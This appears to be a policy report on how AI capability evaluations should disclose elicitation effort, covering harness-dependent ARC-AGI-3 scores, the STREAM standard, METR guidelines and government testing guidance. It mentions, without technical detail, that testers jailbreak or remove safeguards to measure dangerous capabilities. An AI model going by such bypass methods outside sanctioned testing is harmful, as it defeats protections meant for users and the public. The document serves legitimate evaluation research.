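# Proposed standards for disclosing elicitation effort in AI evaluation reports

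## What elicitation effort is and why a score depends on it

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what an AI model can do in some area, such as writing software, breaking into computer networks or answering questions in biology. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and outside bodies such as government institutes and non-profit organisations run them too. The scores often appear in a model report (sometimes called a model card or system card), which a developer publishes to describe a model and its tests. Customers use the scores to choose between products, and developers and governments use them to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

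A model's score depends partly on how testers word each task, which tools they let the model use and how long they let it work. A model that fails under one set of choices may succeed under another. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a trained model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so that they can be measured at the level the evaluation's purpose requires, which need not be the highest level the model could reach. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop testing methods.

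Elicitation effort is the work and resources that go into drawing out a model's capabilities in a test: people's time and skill, compute (the processing power that models run on), and the number of approaches the testers try. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how large that effort was. Standards for model reports now call for developers to disclose parts of it.

### How testers bring out a model's abilities

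Prompting takes the least effort of the elicitation techniques. Testers rewrite the instructions to remove an ambiguity, or ask the model to plan before it answers. They can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The scaffold usually also controls what the model can remember from earlier steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also describes scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

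Testers also raise scores by having the model attempt a task several times, then keeping the best answer or counting the task as solved if any answer is right. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training on material related to the task. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, can affect the score because a refusal can look like inability. For harmful tasks, testers therefore ask the developer for a version without safeguards, or try to get round them with specially written inputs known as jailbreaks.

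AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Letting a model work for longer can also help. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process or produce on a task, measured in short pieces called tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports an AISI study in which models solved about 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25 percent when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens.

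Elicitation can also inflate a score. Testers who keep adjusting a prompt against the same test items may end up with one that works only on those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises testers to tune on one set of items and report results on another.

### One model, two scores

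A recent case shows how much the choice of harness can change a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed evaluation that testers apply to many models) made up of small puzzle games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes an action and sees what changes. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Scoring rewards using fewer actions. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero.

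On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two headline scores for the model on a set of games it keeps private. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. It also reports the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

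| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

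The two harnesses differ in how they handle memory. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write down any information it needs to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also condenses long conversations so that they don't overflow, which OpenAI calls compaction. The headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, since at maximum effort Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 98.6 percent in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

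ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable things to measure, and the two scores can differ without either being wrong.

OpenAI's staff had identified the same two features some weeks earlier, while investigating a poor result for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction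 raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

### Set-up, effort and sufficiency

A report on Astra's result could disclose the set-up that produced the score, the effort that went into finding that set-up, and evidence that more effort would have changed the score little.

The set-up is the final configuration: the model version, prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings (which control the randomness of the output), budget and safeguards. ARC Prize discloses much of this by labelling the harness for each score and publishing its testing code, configuration files and replays of the games. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that omits such information as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Readers who know the set-up can avoid some bad comparisons.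 After the Astra launch, many accounts compared its 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison, and gives the proper one as 62.7 against 7.8.

Effort is much harder to find in the public record of this case. OpenAI explains what its staff noticed and what they changed, which is more than many reports offer, but it doesn't give the hours spent or the number of changes that failed. ARC Prize's page on Astra doesn't describe the work behind either harness. Some of that work involved both organisations. In July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over how to test its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet was willing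 to let developers use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That condition doesn't require developers to report the work they did to find those settings.

That search matters when comparing Astra with its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model was run at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short. NVIDIA later ran Opus 5 in its own agent system, with persistent memory and a supervising component, and reported 100 percent on the public games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its system, since the reasoning setting and much else had also changed, and the public games are a different set from the one behind ARC Prize's figure. Still, it would be rash to attribute the whole gap between Opus 5's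 30 percent and Astra's 99.9 percent to the models.

Evidence of sufficiency would show that further work could raise the score only a little. The testers might plot the score against the token budget and find that it had levelled off, or a second team might try to improve the result and fail. Such evidence is hardly necessary for Astra's 99.9 percent, because the score can barely rise further. The 62.7 percent is plainly not the limit of what Astra can do, since it scored much higher with the other harness. Most published scores fall between these two cases and have no second run for comparison. A reader who is told the harness then knows the set-up, but not how hard anyone looked for a better one or whether a better one existed.

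Evidence about whether elicitation effort was sufficient is useful even when it shows that the effort fell short. AISI ran simulated network attacks with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview under a budget of 100 million tokens, and reported that performance was still rising at that limit and would probably keep rising beyond it. Because AISI disclosed this, readers know to treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

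### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score can come from a weak model or from a weak test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper contains a clear example. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent with no harness and 97.1 percent with a hand-built one. In another game it scored 0.0 percent both ways. Without the harness runs, the two zeros would look identical, even though the model could play the first game almost perfectly once someone supplied the right strategy. The second zero remains open to doubt, since a different harness might have raised it.

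The foundation instead concluded from these results that a score obtained with a harness built for particular games reflects the ingenuity of the harness's builders more than the general intelligence of the model, and at first it kept harnesses off its official leaderboard. That position is reasonable for a benchmark of general intelligence but not for a safety test, because the danger is the same whether the ingenuity comes from the model or from the person using it.

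The ambiguity matters most when a developer claims that a dangerous capability is absent. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test without cheating has shown that it can do so, but a failure shows only that the model failed under the conditions the testers tried. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through "The Last Ones", one of its simulated networks. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that every model failed, and a reader could easily have concluded that none had the ability. A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test. Mythos Preview could not complete a range designed around attacks on industrial control systems, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network.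 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Incentives make this worse. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to ask why its model did badly at puzzle games, and its staff traced the problem to the harness. A developer has much less reason to look for a fault when its model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge, because a low score on that test is welcome.

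A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore holds only up to some level of effort, and it matters whether attackers could exceed it. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the compute available to them. Some developers accept that their tests should reflect this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to match the resources it uses for elicitation to those of the attackers it has in mind. The assessment scores that commitment at 75 percent and calls for more detail on what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much compute it used for fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot check such a commitment without these details.

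### Five things a report can disclose about effort

Most of what goes into elicitation falls under five fields:

- **People's time:** the hours or days that staff spend trying to improve the model's performance.
- **Compute:** the processing that testers use, both in the search for a good set-up and in the final run.
- **Iterations:** the number of prompts, scaffolds, settings and fine-tuned versions that testers try, including those they discard.
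- **Access:** what the developer lets testers use or see, such as a version without safeguards, the model's private reasoning or the means to fine-tune it.
- **Expertise:** the testers' skill in elicitation and their knowledge of the subject under test.

The Astra case touches all five fields, but unevenly. ARC Prize's table gives the cost of the final runs, which is only part of the compute. Its list of reasoning levels accounts for a few of the iterations. On access, the foundation says it could not see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved. OpenAI's staff had expertise that an outside tester would struggle to match, because they knew how the company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. There is no public figure for the time anyone spent. Even complete entries in all five fields would leave some doubt about how two developers' results compare, because the fields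 record only inputs.

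## The STREAM standard for model reports

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", sets out what developers should disclose about their tests for dangerous capabilities. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga, Samira Nedungadi and five colleagues published version 1 in August 2025 as *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Two of the eight, Tom Reed and Luca Righetti, are at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The three lead authors separately extended a checklist Righetti had written for analysing model reports, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, chosen for their experience in transparency standards, chemical and biological evaluation design, or research on chemical and biological misuse.

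Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outside readers can use it to decide whether a report tells them enough to judge an evaluation. It covers only reporting, so a developer that ran a badly flawed evaluation could still meet every criterion by describing it fully. STREAM warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The details must appear in the model report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for human experts' scores on a benchmark if they appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

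Version 1 applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues limited it partly to keep the standard easy to use and partly because they lacked the capacity to cover more. They left out red-teaming, in which testers probe a model freely for weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. Participants in these studies do much of the eliciting, and one who doesn't know that the model can read a photograph of a failed experiment will get less out of it. The appendix therefore advises evaluators to disclose participants' earlier experience with AI and any training in using it.

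*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), published two months after the standard, still described version 1 as the latest and recommended similar work on other kinds of risk. GovAI's page for the standard mentioned no successor in January 2026, and no edition for cyber or any other domain appears to exist. Much of the standard would transfer to cyber tests. Its elicitation criteria concern prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets, and one provision already covers agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a task in many steps. The threat criteria would need new content because they deal with pathogens and chemical agents.

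### Grades and template

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of results. Graders apply most of them to each benchmark separately, but apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking of answers, so a single benchmark rarely has to meet all 28.

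Each criterion has a list of "minimum" items and a further list for "full credit". A report that contains every minimum item partially satisfies the criterion and earns half a point. If it also contains all or most of the full-credit items, it satisfies the criterion and earns one point. A report missing any minimum item earns nothing for that criterion, even if it contains full-credit items. STREAM considers a report too thin for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion, but includes the half point to recognise developers who make an honest but incomplete attempt.

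To minimise personal judgement in grading, STREAM's authors had five people score two model reports with a near-final version of the rubric, then clarified its wording. Some judgement remained when Reed and colleagues later applied the finished version. Two analysts assessed most benchmarks independently, and all three authors met to settle the differences, deciding a few cases by majority vote.

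The standard also includes a three-page template of tables and partly written sentences for developers to complete. One part is for details that apply to all the chemical and biological tests, and the other is for details specific to each benchmark. Developers may change or ignore the template, since only the criteria determine the grade.

### The criteria that bear on elicitation

Three STREAM criteria deal directly with elicitation, and two of the criteria on model performance add information about it. The table condenses them from the detailed rubric in the standard's Appendix C.

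| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which had the full set of safeguards | A clear label for the version used in each test; if the developer did not test the released model, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
| 3.ii Safeguards | The relevant safeguards, and whether testers tried to bypass them or used a version without them | The safeguards active on each version; how rigorous the bypass attempts were, or why there were none; how far refusals affected the result |
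| 3.iii Techniques | How testers prompted the model; the sampling strategy; whether the model had tools or a scaffold; any fine-tuning | How testers designed the prompts, with examples; the tools and scaffold; ceilings on tokens or time; sampling parameters; the data or methods behind any fine-tuning |
| 4.ii Uncertainty | A measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs behind the score, and the uncertainty in figures |
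| 4.iii Other conditions | Whether testers also ran the benchmark under substantially different conditions, and the outcome | Whether the report includes the highest score from any condition; whether testers checked the training data for benchmark content, and the outcome |

Criterion 3.i addresses differences between the model tested and the model released. An earlier version may be weaker than the released model, and a version without safeguards does not always score higher than one with them. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological evaluations, and they suggest that the training used to remove refusals may also damage a model's performance. A reader who doesn't know which version produced a low score could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's capabilities.

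Under 3.ii, a developer must describe how rigorously its testers tried to get past the safeguards, but the standard does not specify how to measure rigour. Developers may withhold methods that would help attackers if they share them with a third party. A separate report, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends standardised reporting of how easily testers can bypass safeguards and how the model performs once they have. It also recommends reporting separately on each major form in which a company offers the model, because the safeguards can differ. These results would be easier to compare across companies than each developer's own description of its rigour.

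Criterion 3.iii is the broadest. A developer can meet much of the minimum in a few sentences, and can either list the model's tools or state that it had none. Full credit requires more, though a developer that uses an open-source scaffold only has to name it. STREAM justifies the criterion by arguing that outsiders can't easily verify whether testers have fully elicited a model, so reports must describe the elicitation in enough detail for readers to "judge its adequacy themselves". This is demanding, and Reed and colleagues found full details of elicitation in none of the three reports they graded.

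### Repeated runs and changed conditions

Full credit on criterion 4.ii requires reporting the number of runs, which doesn't measure elicitation effort because each run is a pass through the benchmark in the same set-up. In the standard's example, an imaginary developer runs its benchmark ten times and reports a mean of 47.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42.1 to 52.5. The ten runs show how much the score varies by chance, but not whether anyone tried a second prompt.

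Criterion 4.iii comes closer to effort, because it concerns ablations, in which testers change part of the set-up and measure how the score responds. A developer must report the results or state that it ran no such tests. The authors hope that this will make it harder to publish only the conditions that suit the developer's argument. They illustrate the criterion with an invented table, which has the following content. (It attributes the 47.3 percent to five runs, where the example for 4.ii has ten.)

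| Elicitation | Budget | Sampling | Mean score (95% interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard: 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| Additional scaffolding | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| Additional scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

Additional scaffolding alone raises the mean by 5.3 points, but the two confidence intervals overlap considerably and chance could produce a gap of that size. Extending the budget and keeping the best of five attempts adds another 11.1 points. Because both change in the same row, a reader can't tell how much each contributed, and keeping the best of five would raise the score even if the larger budget had no effect. Another row reporting the mean of five runs with the extended budget would have separated the two effects.

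The choice of row could decide a safety finding. In the standard's example for criterion 1.ii, an imaginary developer treats any score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, and requires further testing if the model scores above that. The two examples may not concern the same test. If they did, the model would score well below 60 percent with standard elicitation and above 60 percent in the most heavily elicited condition.

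The main text of the standard and Appendix C differ on what 4.iii requires for full credit. Under the main text, a developer qualifies by giving summary statistics for the variations or explaining why it ran none. Appendix C, which Reed and colleagues used for their grading, requires the developer to confirm whether the report includes the highest score obtained under any condition. This addition is useful because a developer that obtained 63.7 percent and published only the 47.3 would have to acknowledge that a higher score existed. But it would not have to disclose how many conditions it had tried, and the highest of three scores is much weaker evidence of a model's limit than the highest of three hundred.

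### Where the example texts exceed the rules

STREAM illustrates exemplary disclosure for each criterion with a passage from an imaginary model report. The passages on elicitation include a good deal about effort. For criterion 3.ii, the imaginary developer discloses that its red team used 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways to get around content filters and three ways to retrieve knowledge that the developer had tried to remove. The team developed them over six weeks in 240 person-hours, about what one full-time employee would work in that time. After the model refused many of the questions in one benchmark, staff spent another 12 person-hours on techniques for that benchmark alone.

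The passage for 3.iii describes a larger effort, in which six full-time researchers work for eight weeks on elicitation for the developer's in-house evaluations. Outside specialists spend 120 person-hours on adversarial prompts, and subject experts contribute 40 hours of advice. The researchers begin with a representative sample of the questions and read the transcripts for failures unrelated to the model's ability, then try a range of prompts, scaffolds and tools. At 40 hours a week, the researchers' time comes to 1,920 hours, eight times what the red team spent on the safeguards.

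STREAM requires very little disclosure of elicitation effort. The elicitation criteria mention the developer's time only in 3.ii, as an example of how a developer might describe the rigour of its bypass attempts. The developer could instead count techniques or describe the rigour some other way. Criterion 3.iii does not require developers to report hours, team size or the number of approaches tried. It does require "resource ceilings", but these are limits on the model's tokens or running time and don't show how much effort the developer put into elicitation as a whole.

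Neither the template nor the rubric closes this gap. The template's elicitation table has seven rows: resource allocation, sampling strategies, scaffolding and tools, prompting, sampling parameters, fine-tuning, and methods of bypassing safeguards. "Resource allocation" again means limits on the model's resources, and the row on bypassing safeguards asks for the strategies but not the time they took. A developer could fill in every row and omit even the hours that 3.ii suggests. Appendix C divides 3.iii into twelve items, none of which covers staff time, the testers' expertise or the number of approaches they discarded. A developer has to briefly describe how it designed its prompts and might mention some of this there, but it can comply without doing so.

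McCaslin and colleagues say that their examples contain more than a developer needs for compliance. They don't explain why hours and iterations are optional, but two of their stated goals might account for it. They wanted to avoid giving safety teams much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and they removed items whose value to outside readers wasn't clear.

The example for 3.iii covers the core team's size and time in one sentence, so the extra work can hardly be the obstacle. STREAM also requires figures for time elsewhere. To earn full credit, a developer that compares its model with human experts must disclose how it motivated the experts and how long they spent on a typical question. Another criterion requires an estimate of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

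A stronger objection is that a developer could report an impressive number of hours without giving readers much useful information, since a thousand hours of unskilled prompting may achieve less than a specialist does in a week. The natural remedy is to disclose the testers' qualifications alongside their hours. STREAM already requires reports to give the qualifications of the people who mark a model's answers and of those who take the test as a human comparison, but not of those who try to elicit the model's best performance. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, also leaves gaps. It undertakes to disclose the frameworks, scaffolds, tools and settings behind its results, but its list of disclosures does not include staff hours or discarded approaches.

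To address whether more effort would have raised the score, criterion 6.iii requires a developer to forecast how performance might improve as elicitation techniques develop over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if it plans to release the model openly. In the example, the developer expects users to improve the model's performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months, based on past trends and some preliminary testing. Readers can at least learn from this that the developer doesn't regard its score as a ceiling. However, the developer doesn't have to run any experiment to support the forecast, and a brief explanation is enough to meet that part of the requirements for full credit.

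### Grading a report that omits the scaffolds it tried

On a strict reading of Appendix C, a report that only names the scaffold, lists the model's tools and gives the token limit gets no credit for 3.iii. The minimum also includes a description of how testers prompted the model and which sampling strategy they used. The token limit is a full-credit item, so it can't make up for either omission.

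The developer could bring the report up to half a point by adding two sentences, one on the prompts and one stating that testers scored one answer per question. If the developer did no fine-tuning, six full-credit items remain: the prompt design process, example prompts, tools, scaffold, resource ceilings and sampling parameters. Assuming the scaffold is open source, so that naming it is enough, the report already covers three of the six. Stating the temperature, a sampling parameter, would make four, which a grader could reasonably count as "most". The report would then satisfy 3.iii without any mention of how many scaffolds the testers tried.

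The other criteria don't reliably require developers to disclose the number either. Criterion 4.ii concerns repeats of the final set-up. Under 4.iii, the developer must state whether it ran the benchmark with major variations, but it is unclear whether trials of discarded scaffolds count, especially if testers tried them on only a sample of the questions. The confirmation about the highest score would help a little, but a developer could leave it out. It is one of three full-credit items, and a developer that tested for benchmark content in its training data and reported the outcome would have the other two, which by a literal count is also "most".

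Readers could still spot some signs of weak elicitation, such as an 8,000-token limit on a long task or a scaffold that other testers abandoned a year ago. If the benchmark is public, an outside team could also try a better set-up and publish the result, but this is often impossible for chemical and biological tests because many of the questions are private. And if the scaffold and budget look reasonable, readers have no specific reason to object, even if the elicitation was weak.

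Two developers could describe the same respectable set-up in the same words and each report a score of 50 percent. Their reports would earn the same grade under STREAM, even if Developer A took a standard scaffold and ran the benchmark as soon as the software worked, while Developer B built forty scaffolds over two months and found that the standard one did best. Developer A's model may well be capable of much more, since nobody looked for a better set-up. Developer B has better grounds for thinking that its model is near its limit, at least with the methods its staff know.

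Developer B's score could also be too high. Even if all forty scaffolds were equally good, their measured scores would differ by chance, and the top score would likely be a lucky one. The interval for standard elicitation in the invented ablation table implies a standard error of about 2.65 points. If each scaffold's score had an independent error of that size, the highest of the forty would on average be about 5.7 points above its true level, slightly more than the table attributes to additional scaffolding. Rerunning the chosen scaffold would remove luck that varies from run to run, but not the advantage of tuning it to particular questions.

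A reader who knew about the forty attempts would at least know to ask whether Developer B had kept some questions aside for the final score. STREAM has no item for disclosing whether questions were kept aside. In its example for 3.iii, the researchers develop their approach on a sample of the benchmark's questions, and it is unclear from the passage whether those questions also count towards the reported result.

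## Recording what was tried: guidance from METR and government testing institutes

A developer can disclose how many scaffolds it tried only if its staff kept count. STREAM asks how testers designed their prompts, which a developer can describe briefly from memory. Recording the search for a good set-up takes more discipline, because testers must note every set-up they tried, including those they abandoned, along with why they tried it and how it affected the score. METR and several government institutes have published guidance on how to run such a search, and some of it covers record-keeping.

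### METR's guidelines of March 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, published guidelines on elicitation in March 2024. A score should reflect what users or attackers could get out of a model with a plausible amount of further work, but evaluators can't do all of that work before every test. METR therefore proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and treat each one according to how easily someone could fix it.

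Evaluators using this method improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a separate test set. Basic elicitation includes the best available scaffold and at least some fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and acts on its own. If evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use the one that performs best, or justify leaving some untested.

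METR sorts the remaining failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals and bugs that cut off part of the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls the third kind a trade-off because a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

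Evaluators should correct spurious failures even on the test set. They can repair the fault and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the attempt as a success. For real failures, they should make an honest effort to fix them on the development set, but leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. They may treat trade-offs as either kind of failure.

Sorting failures into real and spurious can change the score considerably. If a model passes 30 of 100 tasks and the evaluators judge 12 failures to be spurious and count them as successes, they would report 42 percent. A stricter team that accepted only four of the 12 would report 34 percent from the same runs. What counts as a real failure also changes as tools improve. One of METR's examples was the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs on a long task into its limited working memory. OpenAI's compaction feature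 now does this automatically.

METR recommends that the testing team read every test run in which the model fell short of the best possible score and explain why in a closing report. The report should address any warning signs, such as a development score far above the test score, which suggests that the team tuned the model to particular tasks. The team should also declare that it knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and doesn't expect another team to do much better on the test set. METR does not expect the team to rule out every improvement, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find a good one within a week. It suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve performance.

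These declarations would tell a reader much more than a score alone, but they depend on development work that the report doesn't have to show. Under METR's guidance, an outside reviewer would check the procedure by reading transcripts of the test runs. One acceptable explanation for a failure is that the evaluators tried to fix it on the development set and couldn't. A reviewer couldn't confirm this from the test transcripts, and METR doesn't ask for the report to include a log of the development work.

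METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It does not appear to have revised them since. The text still includes a promise to give a figure for one of the checks once METR has completed a full trial run. In 2025, METR published separate advice on running agent evaluations.

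### The UK protocol and the American draft

The UK institute's elicitation protocol, also from 2025, focuses more on the experiments that lead up to the final set-up. AISI found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer between models and tasks, so its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising them. Under the resulting checklist, researchers establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, in which information about the test items gets into development. The checklist also covers how to fix glaring failures and work through prompting techniques that might help.

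Researchers at AISI report both negative and positive results in a consistent format so that their colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Disclosing the failures would also help outside readers see how hard a team searched, but AISI describes the practice as internal knowledge sharing. It would like the wider field to exchange results "responsibly", but doesn't specify which of its own results it would release.

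The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further on public reporting, but only in a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems.

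NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Guidance that other governments' institutes completed in July still cites the initial public draft. The NIST centre responsible has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). In November 2026 it sought comments on a separate draft about evaluating uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

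*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, goes through the draft practice by practice. Under the draft, evaluators should document their protocol settings and track results as they run the evaluation. In their reports, they should share details and data, consider giving results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

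Transcripts of the final runs could expose many of the failures that METR calls spurious, such as a scaffold cutting off the instructions or a model repeatedly refusing. The Princeton researchers give an example of what final scores alone would miss. In a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules they checked. But transcripts of the final runs contain nothing about abandoned set-ups. The reporting practices that the Princeton researchers discuss do not cover these either, though their comment is about the reliability of AI agents, so they had little reason to raise the matter.

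### What the International Network asks evaluators to log

The most explicit rules on recording what was tried come from a guidance document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice guidance, completed to coincide with a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and it builds on the NIST draft and the UK protocol.

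Whenever evaluators adjust a prompt or setting, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also keep clear records of the settings they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. The Network says the purpose of these records is to let others assess whether the final protocol was a fair test of the model.

An invented example shows what such a log might contain. An evaluator is tuning a set-up on 72 questions:

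| Change | Reason | Correct answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | Baseline | 31 of 72 | Starting point |
| Ask for the final answer on its own line | The automatic grader missed correct answers | 37 of 72 | Keep |
| Add a worked example | The model misread some questions | 35 of 72 | Discard |
| Raise reasoning effort from medium to high | The model gave up early on long problems | 41 of 72 | Keep |

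A report of only the final set-up would mention the answer format and the high reasoning effort. From the log, a reader also learns that the evaluator tried only three changes, that the last one still produced a gain, and that nobody tried a tool or a different scaffold. The reader could reasonably suspect that more elicitation would have raised the score further.

The Network also wants evaluators to divide the test items into three non-overlapping sets. An exploratory set of a few items, such as two to five, is for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings. An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, is only for the final reported result, and evaluators should not look at it during tuning. A benchmark of 100 questions might therefore provide three for exploration, 72 for tuning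 and 25 for the final score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark wouldn't need to use 70 percent of it for tuning.

The separation fails if evaluators see a disappointing final score, return to tuning and then use the evaluation set again. Another of the Network's rules, that evaluators should keep full logs and label each run by purpose, such as debugging, development or final testing, would help a reviewer catch this. Several "final" runs with different prompts would be a warning sign. With preregistration, in which researchers fix their plan before they collect data, a reviewer could also compare the logs with the plan. The Network defines preregistration in its glossary and calls it best practice, but does not make it a step in the guidance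 itself.

The log also helps readers compare models. The Network insists that evaluators grade every model's answers in the same way, but it allows them to use different prompts and settings when they want to find out what each model is capable of. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. When the prompts differ, a reader needs to know whether the evaluators worked equally hard to find good prompts and settings for each model, and the obvious place to check is the two models' logs.

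Agentic evaluations are outside the document's scope. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to them, but refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design and agent reliability. This is a serious gap because agentic test results depend heavily on the scaffold and token budget. The three-way split may also be unworkable for these tests. A test with a single simulated network cannot be split, and an evaluator with ten long tasks might keep two for the final score. If each task is attempted once and marked pass or fail, that score can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

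### How trying more prompts inflates a score

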